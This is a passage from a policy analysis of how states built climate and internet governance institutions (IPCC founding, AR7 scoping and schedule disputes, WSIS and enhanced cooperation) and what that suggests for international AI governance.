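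Players in these games at least knew the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) withheld them and found that cooperation suffered particularly badly, although groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that other researchers have not found this extra harm. The timing of a danger can also be uncertain. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization* (2020), groups of six knew how much they needed to contribute but not when the game would end. In one version, a die roll could end it after any round from the eighth onward. Under this uncertainty, players reciprocated more but also became more polarised.

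These experiments tested students, and governments differ from them in ways that could change the result. The players were equally rich and equally exposed, each decided alone, and a mistake cost them a few euros. Ministers answer to voters and companies, their countries differ widely in wealth and risk, and they meet the same counterparts for decades. Repetition probably helps, judging by the gap between the one-shot and ten-round games. Inequality might well hurt. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports an experiment with real negotiators, but it measured how they revised their temperature predictions after seeing climate projections and did not ask them to pay for anything. The student experiments are therefore better evidence for why an uncertain threshold weakens cooperation than for how much it would weaken a treaty.

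The experiments also left out most of what treaties do. Players could not punish one another or exclude free-riders from the rewards. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that negotiators who cannot identify a precise threshold should create such incentives themselves. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, so if enough countries join, staying out costs more than it saves. The treaty's design then encourages cooperation, as a precise threshold did in the laboratory. This is a reason to start work on design before the science is finished.

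### When ignorance helps

Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, observe that governments often use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but that several economists have concluded that uncertainty can help governments agree. Suppose a treaty costs each of two states 4 and will yield 12 to one of them, but nobody knows which. Each state has an even chance of receiving the 12, so each expects a net gain of 2 (6 minus 4) and signs. If they find out who will benefit before signing, the winner stands to gain 8 and the loser to lose 4, so the loser refuses. The treaty would still give the two states a combined gain of 4, and the winner could persuade the loser to sign by paying it more than 4, but a government would find it hard to defend such a payment at home.

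In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), the political scientist Oran Young brought the idea of a "veil of uncertainty" into the study of international agreements. He borrowed the term from Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who had used it to explain how people agree on constitutions. States are behind the veil when they cannot predict how a set of rules will affect them over time. Such a state has reason to prefer rules that would be tolerable even for a state that does badly under them, because it might be that state.

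Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, models this with two countries. Each benefits from every unit of pollution that either cuts, but by an unknown amount, with any value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each additional unit costs more to cut. Kolstad measures how hard an agreement is to reach by the payment needed to make both countries willing to do what is best for them jointly. If their costs are equal, no payment is needed before they learn their benefits. Afterwards, one is needed whenever one country's benefit is more than about 1.4 times the other's, which happens about 71% of the time under these assumptions. Kolstad concludes that the prospect of learning is a reason to agree sooner, and that delay can be very costly.

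With more countries, some can stay out and enjoy the benefits anyway. Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, start from a three-country model by Na and Shin. If the countries negotiate before they know their individual benefits, all three join and stay. If they negotiate afterwards, at most two do, and sometimes none. Finus and Pintassilgo find that this result holds only if the countries are unsure how the benefits will be divided, rather than how large they will be overall, and cannot compensate each other. With a suitable system of payments, they find, differences between countries become an advantage. With more than three countries, some may stay out even if they negotiate before knowing their individual benefits.

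Kolstad's *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (2003) draws a similar distinction between uncertainty about the whole problem and uncertainty about who gains. This distinction may help explain a disagreement that he reports elsewhere. After studying a century of public health agreements, the economist Richard Cooper concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically while the costs are certain and the benefits are not. If governments doubt that a treaty will benefit anyone, the veil of uncertainty can't help them, because they have no known gain to share. In the two-state example, both states know that there is a gain of 12 to share.

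The example also assumes that states judge a treaty by its average result. A cautious government might reject an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 4. Once a state learns that it has lost, it will want to leave if it faces further losses under the treaty. Young (2012), in *Sugaring off*, expects states to prepare for this. The more uncertain they are about how a treaty will affect them, the more likely they are to attach conditions, ask for easy exits or set an expiry date. Uncertainty may therefore make signatures easier to get but less valuable, unless the treaty penalizes withdrawal or compensates the loser.

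The IPCC provides a partial test, because member states must approve the summaries of its reports line by line. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, analysed how governments argued over 574 scientific statements in the summaries of six reports. The main division was between older industrial powers such as the United States and newer ones such as India, which disagree about who should carry the burden, rather than between heavy polluters and the countries most vulnerable to climate change. The older and newer powers clashed less over statements that scientists marked as uncertain. Hai argues that big emitters shared an interest in stressing the doubt, but were left to argue about blame once the science was firm.

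The effect is small and imprecise. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and clashed on 22. For them, a change from highly certain to highly uncertain science would correspond to about two more agreements. Hai also warns that governments that agree on vague science may then sign a weak treaty, or none. His evidence therefore supports the claim that certainty can sharpen disputes over who pays, but it does not show that uncertainty produces good agreements.

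### What states do not know about AI

AI presents all three kinds of uncertainty, and research would affect each differently.

There may be a level of capability beyond which people can no longer control an AI system, but researchers have no agreed scale for measuring it, let alone a range as narrow as the 145 to 155 chips in the experiments. They also do not know how likely a catastrophe is. The experiments suggest that fear of catastrophe is least likely to make states cooperate under these conditions, and a scientific panel that halved the uncertainty might not change what governments do. States can sometimes set a limit of their own instead. For example, Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A government could support it without knowing how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous, because the ban would forbid a particular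 act.

Experts also disagree about how bad the damage would be. Uncertainty about the damage did not matter in the Magdeburg game, because every player could see that even the smallest possible loss exceeded the cost of preventing it. Governments cannot be sure of this with AI. A government that expects mostly biased software and some lost jobs may think a cap on training runs would do more harm than it prevents. The needs-first argument seems strongest here, since evidence that raised the lowest credible estimate of the harm could change that government's mind without being exact.

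Uncertainty about who will lead in AI can give states a reason to agree, which research and time may remove. Most states have largely lost this uncertainty already because they do not expect to build frontier systems, which is partly why Pakistan worries that a slowdown would become gatekeeping. The United States and China are less sure which of them will lead, so they might accept even-handed rules more readily now than when one is clearly ahead.

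But that requires them to be realistic about the odds. A treaty that slowed both countries would mainly benefit whichever would otherwise have fallen behind. Suppose the 12 in the two-state example goes to that state, and each government thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of being that state. Each then expects 3 minus 4, a loss of 1, and refuses a treaty that is worth 4 to the pair. Their confidence blocks the treaty just as knowing which state would gain from it would, although they cannot both be right.

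The two states could avoid the problem by agreeing in advance that whichever one benefits will pay 6 to the other. Each would then end up with 2 whatever happened, and neither would have to admit that it might lose the race. Kolstad left such contracts out of his model. He thought they would remove most of the bargaining problem, but that governments were unlikely to sign them.

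## What do the founding and scoping of climate assessments show?

Players in the laboratory games got their facts from the experimenter. Governments need a source of facts that they all accept, and in 1988 they created the IPCC to assess climate change. Scientists had already identified the problem, but governments had agreed on less than this apparent needs-first sequence suggests. Almost forty years later, they cannot agree on when the panel should deliver its next reports.

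### Nine years from conference to panel

In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, to study climate change. WMO's experts reported in 1977 that they expected greenhouse gases to warm the planet, and the agency convened the first World Climate Conference in 1979. Skodvin, in *Origin and Design*, and Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describe what followed. Delegates did not call for any policy, but the conference led to a research programme and a series of workshops in Villach, Austria, which WMO ran with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation.

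At the 1985 workshop, the scientists concluded that warming in the first half of the twenty-first century would exceed any in human history. They spoke as individuals, and most came from developed countries. They also recommended that the workshop's three sponsors set up a small task force, which could consider a global convention if necessary.

The sponsors did so within a year. In July 1986 each nominated two experts to an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. The group had no budget and no clear list of questions to answer, and it did not have to report to anyone, not even its sponsors' governing bodies. Bert Bolin, a Swedish scientist who sat on it, later said it had "no money and no muscle". In 1987 a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund paid for two workshops under its name, where participants proposed a limit on warming of 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala thinks the scientific basis for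 such a general threshold was still questionable ten years later. Governments had little idea what the group was doing, and it met for the last time in 1990.

Meanwhile Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a treaty. States had just signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, and he hoped to repeat that success. He wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, and American agencies discussed his letter during 1986. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first. The Department of Energy dismissed the Villach findings because government officials had not prepared them. It had also tried to promote its own assessment at Villach, without much success. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies.

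The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy would get its official experts, and the White House would gain time. The other two agencies would get a process that might eventually make a convention possible.

The United States was the UN's largest funder and had more expertise in climate assessment than any other country. In May 1987 WMO's congress asked the agency's executive council to arrange suitable mechanisms. About a week later the council asked the secretary-general to work with UNEP on an intergovernmental assessment of the size, impact and timing of climate change. Skodvin dates the council's request to May, and Agrawala dates it to early June. WMO invited governments to join in March 1988, and the panel held its first session that November, with Bolin as chair.

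### What had governments agreed?

When governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, they had agreed that a body made up of states, rather than individual scientists, should assess the evidence, but not whether climate change required them to cut emissions. The White House accepted the panel partly because it postponed that question.

The scope of the assessment was also unsettled. The 1987 resolution did not mention policy responses; WMO and UNEP added them in the summer of 1988. A few weeks before the first session, Malta proposed at the UN that the panel should also consider legal instruments and elements of a future convention. Delegates gave that job to a working group on responses, alongside groups on science and impacts. They had not yet discussed how outside experts would review the reports. The panel's officers took up that question in 1989, and a year later,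 with the first drafts nearly finished, they let two of the working groups choose their own form of review.

The founders agreed on a one-sentence task and worked out much of the rest as they went along. This is closer to agreeing on needs and designing the institution in parallel than to strictly settling needs first.

Agrawala argues that the science in 1985 was probably strong enough for states to go straight to a climate treaty. The evidence on climate change was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when states signed the Vienna Convention, and probably much stronger than the evidence on acid rain when they signed the 1979 treaty on it. In both of those cases, however, a coalition of influential governments already wanted a treaty. No such coalition existed for climate change, where a serious response might mean restructuring the energy sector of almost every country. Better science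 alone would not have produced one, much as agreement on the facts did not settle who should pay in the IPCC debates that Hai studied.

Agrawala also thinks that governments could have founded the panel straight after Villach but no earlier, because the evidence they had in 1979 made them curious about climate change but not seriously worried. If so, about three of the nine years were avoidable delay, and most of the time went on research and workshops that any sequence would have required.

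The advisory group and the IPCC had two sponsors in common, and Bolin worked for both bodies. The sponsors set up the advisory group within a year, and governments ignored it. The IPCC took about three years to set up and has lasted almost four decades. Governments seem to pay more attention to a body when they are members of it, although the advisory group's lack of money and of a clear mandate would have hurt it anyway. In the mid-1980s, Bolin had already told the climate scientist Stephen Schneider that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

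Membership also gave governments control. Skodvin considers this a likely reason for the American proposal, because in 1988 governments had no other political body in which to negotiate over climate policy, and the United States could firmly control the discussion inside the panel. An American official chaired the working group on responses, and the United States reportedly used the position to show that its domestic measures were working and that more were not urgently needed. So the founders persuaded the biggest emitter to take part by offering it a body with very little authority and considerable influence over that body's work.

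### From the first report to the climate convention

The panel finished its first report in 1990, less than two years after its first session. Governments began negotiating a climate convention in 1991 and signed it at the Earth Summit in 1992. This was fast compared with the years of talk that critics of the needs-first sequence expect.

Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the panel's intergovernmental design had taught many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate, and that this was key to the treaty's signing in 1992. Skodvin adds that the working group on responses let governments rehearse the treaty arguments when they had nowhere else to do so. This may also have kept political pressure away from the scientists in the other two groups.

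Their accounts make it likely that the panel helped bring about the convention, but other factors also favored one. UNEP had been planning a convention since 1985, and part of the US government supported one. In June 1988, at the start of a hot summer that drew public attention to climate change, a conference in Toronto called for countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The conference could have contributed to the convention, although Agrawala shows that it came too late to explain the decision to found the panel, which WMO had taken a year earlier.

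States signed the Vienna Convention on ozone after a few low-key assessments by scientists, without an intergovernmental panel. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba on ozone, did not think climate negotiators could have copied this, because climate change was a political issue from the beginning. If he was right, governments needed a panel to negotiate about climate change, but they would not need one for every problem.

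The convention was also easy to sign quickly because it is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and a decision process and leaves binding detail to later agreements. Its parties promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not specify the level. Although the panel's work informed both this convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments took 23 years to move from that general aim to a temperature limit, which they first wrote into a treaty in Paris. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that analysts credit the panel's fifth set of reports with informing that limit.

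### How scoping works

The founders agreed on one task, but governments have to decide again before every report which questions it should answer. The IPCC calls this stage scoping. It amounts to a needs-first procedure inside a body that already exists. The seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, when governments elected a new chair and other officers, and its main reports went through these steps:

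1. Governments and observer organisations nominated experts for a scoping meeting, and the panel's elected officers, known as the Bureau, chose among them.
2. The experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to plan three reports, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (ways to reduce emissions).
3. The officers turned the results into draft outlines, which list the chapters and what each should cover. The mitigation outline had 15 chapters.
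4. Governments debated, amended and approved the outlines in Hangzhou, China, at a session that began on 24 February 2025. They approved all three on 1 March.
5. The panel then asked for nominations of authors. It selected them in August 2025, and they held their first joint meeting that December.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) records the arguments in Hangzhou over what the reports should cover. India wanted a chapter on monsoons, and Nepal wanted one on mountains. Saudi Arabia objected to concepts it considered uncertain, such as tipping points, and to references to trade and conflict. Russia thought national policies were outside the mitigation group's mandate. Belgium wanted the science report to cover the limits and risks of reflecting sunlight back into space. Kenya asked for broad coverage of losses from climate change, with figures.

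Each of these governments made a claim about what the world needs to know, and the others often disagreed. They still reached agreement within about three months of the experts' meeting. Disputes about an outline may be easier to settle than most because negotiators can add a topic, reword a heading or move something to another chapter, so every government can get some of what it wants.

The session overran by more than 30 hours, and many of the smallest delegations had left before the final decisions. For the first time in the panel's history, the United States did not attend.

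### Six sessions without a schedule

In earlier cycles, governments approved the outlines together with a workplan that fixed the dates. In Hangzhou they could not agree on the dates, so the chair, Jim Skea, proposed approving the outlines, starting to look for authors, and returning to the schedule at the next session. He acknowledged that this departed from practice. As a result, only the schedule had to wait, and the authors are now well into their drafts without an official deadline.

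The schedule has now been in dispute for almost three years.

| Session | What governments did agree | What happened to the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Istanbul, January 2024 | A final synthesis report in 2029 | No dates for the three main reports |
| Sofia, July 2024 | The outline of a special report on cities | No agreement |
| Hangzhou, February–March 2025 | The outlines of the three main reports | Put off to the next session |
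| Lima, October 2025 | The outline of a report on measuring carbon removal | A compromise with longer timelines failed |
| Bangkok, March 2026 | To discuss the schedule, which was not on the draft agenda | No agreement |
| Addis Ababa, October 2026 | To reduce seven possible schedules to four | Chair suspended the session |
| Resumed session online, December 2026 | A partial budget for 2027 | Put off to Singapore, March 2027 |

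*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four options for the report schedule, and the gap between them looks small. All four have the science report ready in April or May 2028. Under one of the faster options, the impacts report would follow in July 2028 and the mitigation report in September, compared with April and July 2029 under the slowest. Governments are therefore arguing about a difference of nine or ten months on two reports.

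The difficulty is that governments will complete the second global stocktake in November 2028, within those months, and a report on mitigation will either be ready for it or miss it. The stocktake is a five-yearly review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, meant to guide the next round of national targets. In Hangzhou, Italy, Ireland and others offered to move the last report by a month or two, but this did not help governments that wanted to publish it in 2029.

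Most developed countries, small island states and many of the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028, so that governments have the latest science when they set their targets (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) records that in Bangkok the Netherlands said reports delivered after the stocktake would be far less relevant to policy. The scientists who lead the working groups deny that the schedule is rushed. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the science group, pointed out that nobody had complained about a similar timetable for the report on cities. Luxembourg answered the objection that the previous cycle took longer by saying that the pandemic had delayed it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session quotes a Pacific island envoy who called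 the delay a "travesty", because people there need the science to save lives.

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. Bomzan, who writes for Third World Network, a group of NGOs sympathetic to their position, makes their case in the most detail. The panel chose its authors in August 2025, which leaves less than three years to write and review the reports. Government reviews would come one after another and overlap with the UN climate negotiations, which many of the same officials attend. A country with a handful of climate specialists would have to skip some of this work, which a large ministry could divide among its staff. Scientists in developing countries also need time to publish their research, because the panel does none of its own and its reports can only assess what is in the literature.

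India also argues that the panel's job is to provide sound science on global warming, which is broader than serving one review. It told the Bangkok session that even if this cycle's reports were ready for the second stocktake, the next cycle's could not be ready for the third. Governments have known for years that the panel's cycle and the stocktakes don't line up. A task group considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake, but it could not agree on any of these options.

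The argument about workload is fair, but many of the governments with the least capacity do not draw the same conclusion from it. Chad, Malawi and Nepal supported the 2028 schedule in Hangzhou, and Antigua and Barbuda later proposed finishing by April of that year. Still, Kenya makes the argument as firmly as Saudi Arabia does, so it is hard to dismiss as an oil exporter's tactic. The countries asking for more time were also the ones that insisted on discussing the schedule in Bangkok, where Saudi Arabia correctly warned that waiting until October would put the budget at risk.

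The long dispute has made it harder for poorer countries to take part. When the Addis Ababa session ran past its closing time, many delegations from the least developed countries and small island states had to leave, and Skea suspended the meeting (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*). The session resumed online. More than 30 African countries had warned the secretariat about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to participate.

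Skea said in April 2026 that the panel could publish the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments fixed the schedule before the end of 2026. They will not discuss it again until March 2027. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have in effect got it, although they persuaded no one and no decision was made.

### A budget that needs everyone's consent

By the end of 2026 the dispute had spread to the panel's budget. The panel's spending has exceeded contributions for the past few years, and some governments objected to budget proposals that they thought assumed a particular schedule. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December session quotes Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explaining that the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has unless governments approve a budget. Without one, author meetings and much of the secretariat's daily work would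 have stopped in January.

Governments agreed on a partial budget in the early hours of 4 December. In the panel's press release, Skea welcomed the "constructive tone" of the talks, but he also called the result a "severe compromise". According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Vautard considered the press release misleading because the work could go on only under very difficult conditions.

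This weakens the argument for founding an institution early so that the veto will protect it. A veto protects the IPCC's mandate, which continues unless governments change it, but not its budget, which runs out unless they all renew it. A state that could never win support for abolishing the panel can still threaten to block its funding. Founders could guard against this by approving funds for a whole assessment cycle, or by letting last year's budget continue until members agree on a new one.

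More consultation before 1988 would hardly have prevented the quarrel about dates, because the founders could not have planned for a stocktake that states would invent 27 years later. But they could have decided who sets the dates, for example by leaving them to the panel's officers once governments had approved an outline. Some members now want to move further from that approach. At the Bangkok meeting, India and Saudi Arabia asked that the panel take all its decisions by consensus, and the Saudi proposal included procedural decisions.

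### How far the comparison with AI goes

This history is encouraging for AI because governments had to agree on so little. They founded a lasting body around one shared task while their views on climate policy were far apart, and they reached a convention four years later. This gives no support for making states settle every need before they build anything, but the fate of the 1986 advisory group suggests that founders still need to ask governments what a new body is for.

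Several conditions that made this possible are missing for AI. When governments founded the IPCC, scientists had been meeting for years and agreed on where temperatures were heading. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about loss of control. The IPCC could also do its job by reading published papers, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models is held by the companies that build them. An AI panel limited to published papers would probably miss some of the most important facts. To see them, it would need the companies' cooperation or a legal right of access, which the IPCC's founders never had to ask states for.

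In 1987 the United States was the biggest emitter and the main architect of the panel. When it missed the Hangzhou session in 2025, the work continued because the science is public and authors from other countries could write the chapters in the outlines. In 2026 the White House rejected global governance of AI outright. Working without the United States would be much harder for an AI body, because many of the leading laboratories are there.

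On the other hand, fewer countries would need to act on AI than on climate. Nearly every economy burns fossil fuels, so a climate treaty needs almost every country, which was a good reason to bring governments from every region into the assessment. The few countries that host frontier AI developers could make a useful treaty among themselves. But the rest of the world would have reason to distrust an assessment that those countries wrote alone, as Bolin said of climate science.

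Speed is the most obvious problem. In the IPCC's seventh cycle, almost two and a half years passed between the election of the new officers and the first meeting of the authors. An AI panel working at that pace would describe systems that developers had already replaced.

The members of the UN's scientific panel on AI are individual experts, so governments do not negotiate its reports line by line, and no single government can delay publication, as has happened at the IPCC. In this respect the panel is more like the 1986 advisory group than the IPCC, although the General Assembly created it and governments know it exists. The design also loses the benefit Ripert valued most in the climate panel, that officials from many countries learned about the problem by having to take part in the work.

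## What do the internet governance summits show?

Governments came much closer to a strict needs-first sequence with the internet than they had with the IPCC. In 2004 and 2005 a UN working group defined the subject, listed its problems, described who should do what, and then set out options for institutions. Governments adopted the definition and created a discussion forum, the one body that nobody opposed. They moved the question of who should hold power over the internet into a separate process, which ended in 2018 without recommendations.

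### A summit about access

Tunisia proposed the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) at an ITU conference in 1998. According to ITU's *Why a Summit on the Information Society*, the purpose was to bridge the digital divide, because most of the world's people had no access to the new technology. The ITU's council later split the summit into two sessions, in Geneva on 10–12 December 2003 and in Tunis on 16–18 November 2005.

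By the time leaders met in Geneva, they were also quarrelling over who ran the internet. The domain name system turns memorable names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on the root zone file, a master list of endings such as .com and .br. The United States had created a private corporation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to manage the system. According to a critical history of the dispute published in 2018 by the Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours governance by non-state actors, the US Commerce Department held the contract with ICANN and had the sole authority to approve changes to the root zone file.

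Other governments found it hard to accept that one state supervised a system they all relied on. Brazil and other large emerging economies pushed hardest for change, and European governments were uneasy too. The American government and most of the companies and technical organisations that ran the network feared that an intergovernmental body would interfere with something that worked.

The summit therefore had to address both the need for investment in poorly connected countries and objections to American oversight, which required the United States to give something up. Richard Hill, a former ITU official, thinks the two problems became entangled. In *Analysis Of The Working Group On Enhanced Cooperation On Public Policy Issues* (2018), he recalls that the digital divide was the main reason for the discussions in 2003, with spam a secondary one, and that people often cited American control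 of ICANN to justify holding them.

The leaders in Geneva recorded that they disagreed about whether the existing institutions were suitable. They asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group to prepare for negotiations in Tunis.

### From a definition to four models

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as individuals and on an equal footing. They met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. Governments had given them four jobs:

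1. Develop a working definition of internet governance.
2. Identify the public policy issues that are relevant to it.
3. Develop a common understanding of the roles of governments, international organisations, companies and civil society.
4. Propose action, "as appropriate".

The members first agreed on criteria for the definition, such as that it should be concise and describe a process. They then surveyed how people already governed different parts of the internet and compared the definitions that others had proposed. They defined internet governance broadly, as the work that governments, the private sector and civil society do, "in their respective roles", to develop and apply the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. This made clear that the subject was much wider than names and addresses. The definition listed who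 takes part but not who decides, and it left "respective roles" open to almost any interpretation.

The members then sorted the policy issues by how well existing organisations covered them. Bodies such as ICANN were already responsible for infrastructure and addresses. For spam, network security and cybercrime, the members wrote that "the nature of global cooperation required is not well defined". Other organisations dealt with intellectual property and trade, which reach well beyond the internet. The members put the needs of developing countries in a separate category.

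The members had agreed not to exclude any issue that might be relevant, and they gave 13 issues the highest priority. The first was American control of the root zone file. Others included spam, which had no agreed definition, and the cost of connections, since internet providers far from the main networks had to pay the whole cost of the international link. A long list is easier to agree on than a short one, because a member can add an issue without anyone giving one up, but negotiators still have to decide what to do first. The members also made some recommendations that they did not assign to any institution.

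They gave governments the role of making policy, laws and treaties, along with "oversight functions". Companies would regulate themselves and develop technology, and civil society would raise awareness and speak for marginalised groups. These roles mostly described what each group already did.

Finally, they turned to institutions. They found no global forum where governments, companies and civil society could discuss internet policy together. Developing countries suffered most from this gap, because bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did not include most of them. The members unanimously recommended a forum with a very light structure, preferably linked to the UN. They could not agree on oversight, so they offered four models. The United Nations acknowledged this disagreement when it announced the results.

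| Model | Who would oversee ICANN's work | Companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Global Internet Council | Governments from every region, under the UN, replacing the US Commerce Department | Advisers |
| No new oversight body | Nobody new, though governments might get a stronger advisory committee within ICANN | Full and equal members of the forum |
| International Internet Council | Governments, on issues that involve national interests | Advisers |
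| Three linked bodies | A committee that a government-led policy council would appoint | Companies lead a reformed ICANN; both are observers on the council and equals in a forum |

For the forum, the needs-first method worked as its supporters would hope. The members identified a function that nobody was performing, which suggested what kind of body was needed. For oversight, the same members used the same definition and list of issues but proposed four incompatible institutions. They agreed that no single government should have "a pre-eminent role", but three of the models would have given the American role to other governments, and the fourth named nobody to take it over.

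The group's members had agreed to this principle as individuals, but the United States, the government it concerned, had not endorsed it. On 30 June 2005, thirteen days after the group's last meeting, the United States announced in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) that it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file.

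### The bargain in Tunis

The European Union proposed a compromise, which it called a new cooperation model, in which governments would develop principles for internet policy but stay out of the network's daily operations. The United States thought this still amounted to intergovernmental control. Condoleezza Rice and Carlos Gutierrez, the US secretaries of state and commerce, made that objection in a letter on 7 November 2005, nine days before the Tunis session. They addressed it to the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, whose country held the EU presidency.

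Accounts differ on whether the letter mattered. JURIST's 2005 news report *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* suggested that it might have been decisive, and the Internet Governance Project also thinks it pushed the EU back. But David Hendon, who negotiated on the EU side, writes in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that it had "no impact at all" on the negotiators and that no minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. His account is first-hand, although negotiators have some reason to play down outside pressure. In any case, the Americans did not need to persuade anyone, because they would still control the file if the talks failed.

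ITU's *Final Report of Subcommittee A* records that, in the final talks, a committee led by Masood Khan, a Pakistani ambassador, met seven times between 13 and 15 November, and that nine delegations and regional groups submitted proposals for a single section of the text. Negotiators reached a deal on the eve of the summit. In the European Commission's *EU brokers deal on progressive internationalisation of Internet governance* (2005), EU officials said that the compromise drew largely on their own proposals.

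In the resulting text, the Tunis Agenda, which the ITU publishes, governments adopted the working group's definition almost word for word. Their declaration that policy authority over the internet is "the sovereign right of States" pleased the governments that wanted more control, while the United States was pleased that they recognised existing arrangements had "worked effectively". They also agreed that all governments should have an equal role in international internet governance. The United States accepted this but kept control of the root zone file.

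The governments split the question of institutions in two. First, they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF) by mid-2006. It would discuss policy, share good practice, help developing countries take part, identify new issues, and make recommendations "where appropriate". It would have no oversight function or binding powers and would not replace any existing body. Within five years, the Secretary-General would consult its participants on whether it should continue.

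Second, they called for "enhanced cooperation", which would enable governments to carry out their responsibilities for internet policy "on an equal footing" and to develop principles that applied worldwide. The Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, involving "all relevant organizations". These organisations were asked for annual performance reports, but the text did not name them or give the process any members or a chair.

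Governments agreed on a design for the forum because it threatened nobody. For enhanced cooperation, they agreed only that it was needed and when it should start. This outcome closely fits Underdal's law, since the government least willing to change the oversight of internet names and addresses set the limit on what could be agreed, and everyone else accepted an agreement within that limit.

None of this took very long. The working group finished in seven months, and governments reached the Tunis deal less than two years after the Geneva session. They adopted the definition within five months and have not changed it since, which is evidence against the criticism that agreeing on needs is very slow. The delay came afterwards, over the question the definition had left open.

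### Enhanced cooperation, 2006–2018

According to the Internet Governance Project, everybody in Tunis knew that "enhanced cooperation" was code for a few hard questions, such as how to reconcile the equality of states with American control of the root. After the summit, the technical organisations, the United States and its closest allies argued for a much weaker meaning. A friendly conversation between a country's domain operator and a government office could count, and people joked about how broad the term had become.

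Some governments and campaigners hoped that the new forum might draft the global principles, since nothing it wrote would be binding. According to the Project, the United States and its industry allies prevented that too, and the process due to start in 2006 "evaporated into thin air". In 2011 India, Brazil and South Africa proposed a UN Committee on Internet-Related Policies as a government-led alternative to the forum, but the plan collapsed when India wavered.

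In December 2012 the General Assembly tried again, asking the chair of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) to set up a working group. The group was to examine what the summit had meant by enhanced cooperation, collect everyone's views, and recommend how to "fully implement" it. According to Digital Watch's *CSTD WG on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC)*, the group's members were 22 governments and 20 representatives of companies, civil society, the technical and academic communities, and international organisations. It worked by consensus and met four times between May 2013 and May 2014.

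The group's chair, Peter Major, described its work in slides for the commission, *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (Major, 2014). The members sent out 18 questions and got 69 replies, about 1,000 pages in all. The replies contained 483 items on public policy issues, compared with the 13 that the 2005 group had singled out. The members cut the list to just over 200 and appointed a smaller team to check which existing bodies dealt with each issue and where the gaps were.

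This was a serious attempt to map needs before choosing an institution, and it did not bring the two sides closer. They disagreed about whether much or nothing had happened since Tunis, and about whether existing bodies were enough. Major noted that they even disagreed about the map, which one side saw as half full and the other as half empty. He advised making recommendations in the order "What? How? Who?", but the members had already met for the last time. They had found common ground on help for developing countries and on barriers to taking part, but Major closed the meeting without recommendations. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, he told the commission that the "complexity and political sensitivity" of the topic had prevented them.

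Hill (2014), in *UN Internet Governance Discussion*, argues that the members should have analysed why earlier discussions had failed to solve the problems that governments had identified before Tunis. They could not do so because they worked by consensus, and there was no consensus that any of those problems remained unsolved. Any member who liked the existing arrangements could therefore prevent the analysis.

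Hill's diagnosis suggests that the missing step might not have helped much. He thinks the United States did not want to change its role in managing names and addresses, telephone and internet operators did not want to lose revenue, and governments disagreed about how to cooperate on security. If so, the obstacles were conflicting interests, which all the participants probably already understood.

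At the summit's ten-year review in December 2015, governments noted their "divergent views" and asked for a new working group to recommend how to "further implement" enhanced cooperation. The request no longer included "fully", one of the words the 2013–14 group had been stuck on. UNCTAD's *Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues* again lists 22 governments and 20 other members. The governments included the United States, Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, but not China.

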